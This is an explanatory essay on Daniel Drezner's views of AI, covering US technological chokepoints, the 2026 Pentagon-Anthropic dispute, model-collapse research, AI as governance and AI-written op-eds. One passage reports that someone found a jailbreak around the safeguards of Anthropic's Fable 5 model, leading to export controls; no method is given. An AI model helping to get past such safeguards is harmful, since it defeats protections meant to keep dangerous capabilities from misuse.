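Drezner questions how much leverage this would give Washington. Experts still disagree about how much countries gain from joining the American stack, so American officials may overestimate their hold on those countries. American leadership in science and technology also relies on universities that attract talent from abroad, and the number of international students dropped by 17% in the fall of 2025, including an estimated 24% drop among graduate students. China began investing more heavily in its own stack after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much American intelligence agencies could collect. Technological dominance can also end suddenly, as Microsoft found when the iPhone weakened its hold on operating software.

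Drezner thinks a dominant state can benefit from occasionally cutting off a user, because the example deters others. If it does so too often, or to its allies, users start looking for alternatives.

### Two tests from 2026

Drezner appears to have written little or nothing about AI in warfare, including its use in the 2026 war with Iran, or about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. Those dealings are still a good test of his dispute with Bremmer.

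Anthropic's Claude was the only leading AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026, according to Wildeford in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. The US military used Claude with Palantir's Maven system to choose and rank targets in Venezuela and Iran, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. AI helped the military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which began on February 28. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also helped commanders choose the weapons.

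Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Shortly before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days to grant unrestricted access. Wildeford reports that Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract. He also threatened to either label the company a "supply chain risk" or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused, and on March 4 the Pentagon formally applied the label, which it had never given to an American company (Rosen 2026). But Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products, on which it reportedly relied extensively.

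This is awkward for Drezner's claim about core national interests. Few national interests are more central than fighting a war, yet the government threatened and punished Anthropic without getting the terms it wanted. Still, Anthropic only had a supplier's power to refuse a sale. The government could look for another supplier, and Anthropic could lose a large customer. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls the designation "legally dubious". If so, Anthropic's best protection was American law, which a company can't provide for itself.

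The government had more success in June. In April Anthropic had offered its Mythos models, which were good at finding security holes in software, only to selected organizations that could use them to fix those holes. So a private company was deciding who could use a tool with obvious value for national security. In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to everyone. Masnick (2026) reports that someone then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and that the Trump administration imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and the newest Mythos model. Anthropic shut off access to both on June 12. The interruption was temporary, and by November the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

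The government acted in about a week, though Bremmer had said that no government could move fast enough to control AI companies. It used powers it already had, so it didn't have to write new rules. But it learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Morgan (2026), in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, reports a related worry from Amy Zegart, an expert on American intelligence, that companies, not governments, increasingly hold the knowledge of the most advanced technologies. If a government relies on companies to tell it about dangers, it can act quickly only on the ones they choose to report.

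In a column published in The Straits Times as *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat warned that if other countries' economies come to rely on AI made and regulated in America, the US government will control the "on-off switch". Drezner would call this a chokepoint, and his Carnegie paper suggests why using it could backfire. Foreign businesses that fear losing access can turn to Chinese models. Anyone can download and run many of these, and Washington cannot switch off a copy that a company already has.

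## How has his view of AI itself changed since ChatGPT?

Drezner has written far more about what people claim for AI than about how well it works, but he has changed his mind about how useful it is. In 2023 he doubted that large language models were much use to his students. By August 2026 he thought AI could be "extremely useful" for academic work.

### Business as usual

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the first full academic year in which students had it began in fall 2023. As it began, Drezner wrote *How ChatGPT Has Not Changed My Plans for This Fall*, in which he compared two professors' responses.

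Corey Robin, a political scientist at Brooklyn College, was worried because his daughter had turned ChatGPT's poor first answers to his essay questions into excellent ones by asking it to revise them. He had assumed that only a student who could write a good essay could get one out of ChatGPT. He now thought that a student just had to recognize good work, which even struggling students can do. Jonathan Zimmerman of the University of Pennsylvania was more relaxed. He advised students not to use AI, because they would be cheating themselves, and asked them to tell him if they did. But he thought it patronizing to make adults write their essays in class.

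Drezner leaned much closer to Zimmerman's view. His graduate students were adults who paid a lot for his courses, and he thought it was their choice if they wanted to learn nothing. He also believed that the students who understood the material least relied on AI most and were the most likely to miss its "glaring errors".

He offered no evidence for this belief, and it only partly answers Robin. A student may recognize a clear thesis without noticing that a treaty cited in the essay never existed. ChatGPT invented facts often enough in 2023 to give Drezner's point some force, but the point would lose it if errors became rarer. His argument about choice also leaves out the other students. A retired professor commented below the post that students had once complained about lax treatment of cheating because they found it discouraging to do honest work and see cheaters get top grades.

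Drezner quoted the essayist Freddie deBoer, with whom he says he rarely agrees, on the technology itself. DeBoer was attacking Ian Bremmer, Drezner's opponent over technopolarity, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, for calling AI's arrival "a Big Bang moment". He asked what these systems could do at present, and whether the software might simply be bad. DeBoer was a little unfair to read the phrase as a comparison with the creation of the universe, since people often use it for any sudden change, but his question about what AI could already do was a good one.

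Drezner himself still believed in "garbage in, garbage out", the old rule that a computer's results can't be better than its data. He also wondered whether flawed AI text would spread and make later models worse. But he acknowledged that AI might keep improving, in which case he might have to adjust his view of its usefulness.

### Does AI get worse by learning from AI?

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues were already studying Drezner's second doubt. They posted a paper on it in May 2023 and published a later version in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Each model tended to be worse than the last at predicting real text. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church building with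 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

When each model learns from text written by the one before it, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of ordinary text, and a model writes 10,000 words for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear at all, in which case neither the successor nor any later model can learn it. Over many generations, the models lose most of the variety in the original text.

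This result depends heavily on discarding the human text. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it, and their models didn't collapse. In a simple case they solved mathematically, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded about 1.64 times the first model's error when the data accumulated. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because old books and web pages don't disappear when AI text arrives.

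Developers can also choose which AI-written text their models learn from. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then filtered out much of the bad text and trained smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them written by its own models. The smaller models became much better at reasoning. Drezner identified a real danger of careless training, but it has not stopped AI from improving.

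Selection is easier when a computer can check the answer, as it can by running a program's tests. No such test can show whether an essay on economic sanctions is right, so Drezner's doubts are more plausible for his own kind of work than for software.

Williams cited the best-known measure of progress, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. It put the figure at about five minutes for GPT-4, the leading public model when Drezner wrote his post. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. The figure has kept doubling every few months, reaching many hours in METR's later estimates.

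Most of these tasks involve software. METR moved to harder ones as models improved, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change can't explain a rise from a few minutes to many hours.

Some evidence also comes from Drezner's own discipline. Richard Nielsen, a political scientist at MIT, had used machine learning for years and doubted that it would transform the social sciences. In *AI Will Drive the Coming Integration of Interpretive and Positive Methodologies*, Nielsen (2026) says he changed his mind between December 2025 and March 2026, after colleagues completed years-long quantitative projects in hours. This is one scholar's testimony, but his experience with the technology and earlier skepticism give it some weight.

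### AI as a way of governing

By the fall of 2025, Drezner was joking that his newsletter had begun to notice that AI "might be kind of a big deal". Most of that post concerned the investment bubble and the slow diffusion of new technologies. But he also recommended an article by Henry Farrell in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, and wrote "Amen" to Farrell's call for political scientists to study how AI might change the way societies govern themselves.

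In *AI as Governance*, Farrell begins with the fact that a large society is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies make it manageable by simplifying it. A price reflects the wishes of many buyers and sellers, a tax office sorts people into categories, and an election turns opinions into a count of votes. Each simplification loses information; the price of a house, for instance, doesn't show why the owner is selling.

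Farrell thinks AI could affect politics in two ways. Existing institutions can use it as a tool for classifying information on an enormous scale. A welfare agency might use it to decide which claims to investigate, or a political party to sort what millions of voters have written. AI may also become a form of governance itself, with its own ways of representing people and coordinating what they do.

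Farrell developed this second idea in *AI as social technology*, a later essay with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They argue that large language models create social relations between their users and the people who wrote the training text. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a dispute with a landlord gets a condensed version of what many strangers have written about it. It is less clear how well the comparison with older institutions holds, since voters can remove a government and buyers can refuse a price, but people whose writing trained a model have no similar way to object to its answers.

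A skeptic could easily accept all this, because AI can change how an institution works without matching human intelligence. In the passage Drezner quoted, Farrell allows that AI may turn out to have limited benefits or incurable flaws. Drezner referred to American leaders relying on "crude AI tools" to inform their decisions.

He gave no example, but ProPublica had reported one that June. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI tool to identify Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that the government might cancel. The tool processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it sometimes valued contracts at $34 million that were worth as little as $35,000. A bad tool can affect policy as much as a good one if officials act on its results. So Drezner kept his 2023 doubts about quality but no longer treated them as a reason to expect little from AI.

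Other political scientists were also taking up AI. In May 2026, a task force of the American Political Science Association released the *Introduction* (2026) to its report on the subject, which covers democracy, public administration, national security, the labor market and other topics.

### The dean and the term paper

As Fletcher's academic dean, Drezner could no longer consider AI only in terms of his own students. In an August 29, 2026 post, he listed five opinions he had formed as the technology changed. He thought AI could help with all kinds of academic research and tasks, but could also tempt people to skip work that good research and writing require. He expected mixed results at best from users without well-developed critical thinking. He saw professors switching to oral exams and handwritten "blue book" exams because they suspected students of using AI for assignments. He was "extremely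 concerned" that paper-writing would disappear as an assignment.

In 2026 Drezner feared that professors would stop assigning papers, whereas Robin had feared that students would stop writing their own. A two-hour exam can show whether students understand the reading, but it doesn't give them time to gather evidence, discover that their first idea was wrong and rebuild the argument. If professors drop papers because some students cheat, students who wanted to write their own lose that choice, a possibility Drezner's 2023 position didn't account for.

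Drezner is concerned because writing papers is a core function of most professions that require a graduate degree. Those professions are adopting AI too, so their members may do less of the writing themselves. Based on his view of critical thinking, Drezner could reply that someone who has never had to build an argument may be a poor judge of one that AI has produced. He believed something similar about weak students in 2023, and it is still his main disagreement with Robin, who thought people could recognize good work they couldn't produce. Drezner didn't cite any evidence on this in 2026 either.

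He admitted that he was still struggling to settle on concrete policies. One option would be to keep the paper and question each student about it afterwards. This would make it risky for students to hand in work they didn't understand, but it would take a lot of professors' time.

### Two op-eds

Drezner then turned from students to two established writers who had used AI that month. The first was Ricardo Hausmann, an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School, who criticized the Trump administration's tariffs in a *Financial Times* column. Hausmann argued that some amounted to an American tax on American companies' foreign earnings. The column built on more than 20 years of his own research.

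A few days later the *Financial Times* added a note to the column saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that the paper's code prohibits using AI in the writing process. The *New York Post* quoted a social media user who called the column the worst "AI slop" they had seen in a major publication. Michael Socolow of the University of Maine complained that it would now be harder to encourage students to write with any individuality.

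Drezner called Hausmann's breach of the paper's rules a "clear ethical foul" but was less sure how serious it was. He quoted Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organization, asking how using AI to shorten a finished column differs from using it to cut 200 words. Drezner concluded that the Ideas Industry considered it an unpardonable sin for a professor to lean on AI in public intellectual work.

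The second writer was the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller, a former mentor to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On August 24 he attacked Bessent in the *Wall Street Journal* for intervening to hold down long-term interest rates on government debt. Druckenmiller thought rising rates were the last thing that might force politicians to control spending. After the detection tool Pangram identified the piece as AI-written, a reporter from the news site NOTUS asked him about it. "Of course I used AI," he replied (Welch 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*). He added that he wrote everything with AI now, for the same reason he used a calculator for math.

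Many readers in finance didn't mind Druckenmiller's use of AI. Peck (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, quotes the former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm, who joked that it was the "sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't wasted his time explaining why Bessent was wrong. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said what mattered was whether a piece contained the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it.

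Others were less forgiving. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the *Journal* did not tell readers about the use of AI, even after Druckenmiller had confirmed it. The technology investor Jason Calacanis called the lack of disclosure "unforgivable". Some of the *Journal*'s newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent, according to *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026). Bloomberg podcast co-host Joe Weisenthal replied to such critics that prominent people had long signed op-eds written by their staff, and that readers should care only whether the writing was good.

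Drezner's subtitle refers to the "unequal terrain" of the Ideas Industry, and Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, also complains of an uneven standard. Druckenmiller seems to have relied on AI at least as much as Hausmann did, but they differed in more than wealth. Hausmann broke his publisher's rule, while the *Journal*'s opinion section said Druckenmiller had broken none. Readers may also expect more from a professor, who grades other people's writing.

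Gigot's defense still partly supports the complaint about inequality. He mentioned the *Journal*'s long relationship with Druckenmiller as a reason to trust that the opinion was his own, and an unknown contributor would have no such relationship. Hausmann would probably have passed Gigot's test because he had two decades of research behind his argument.
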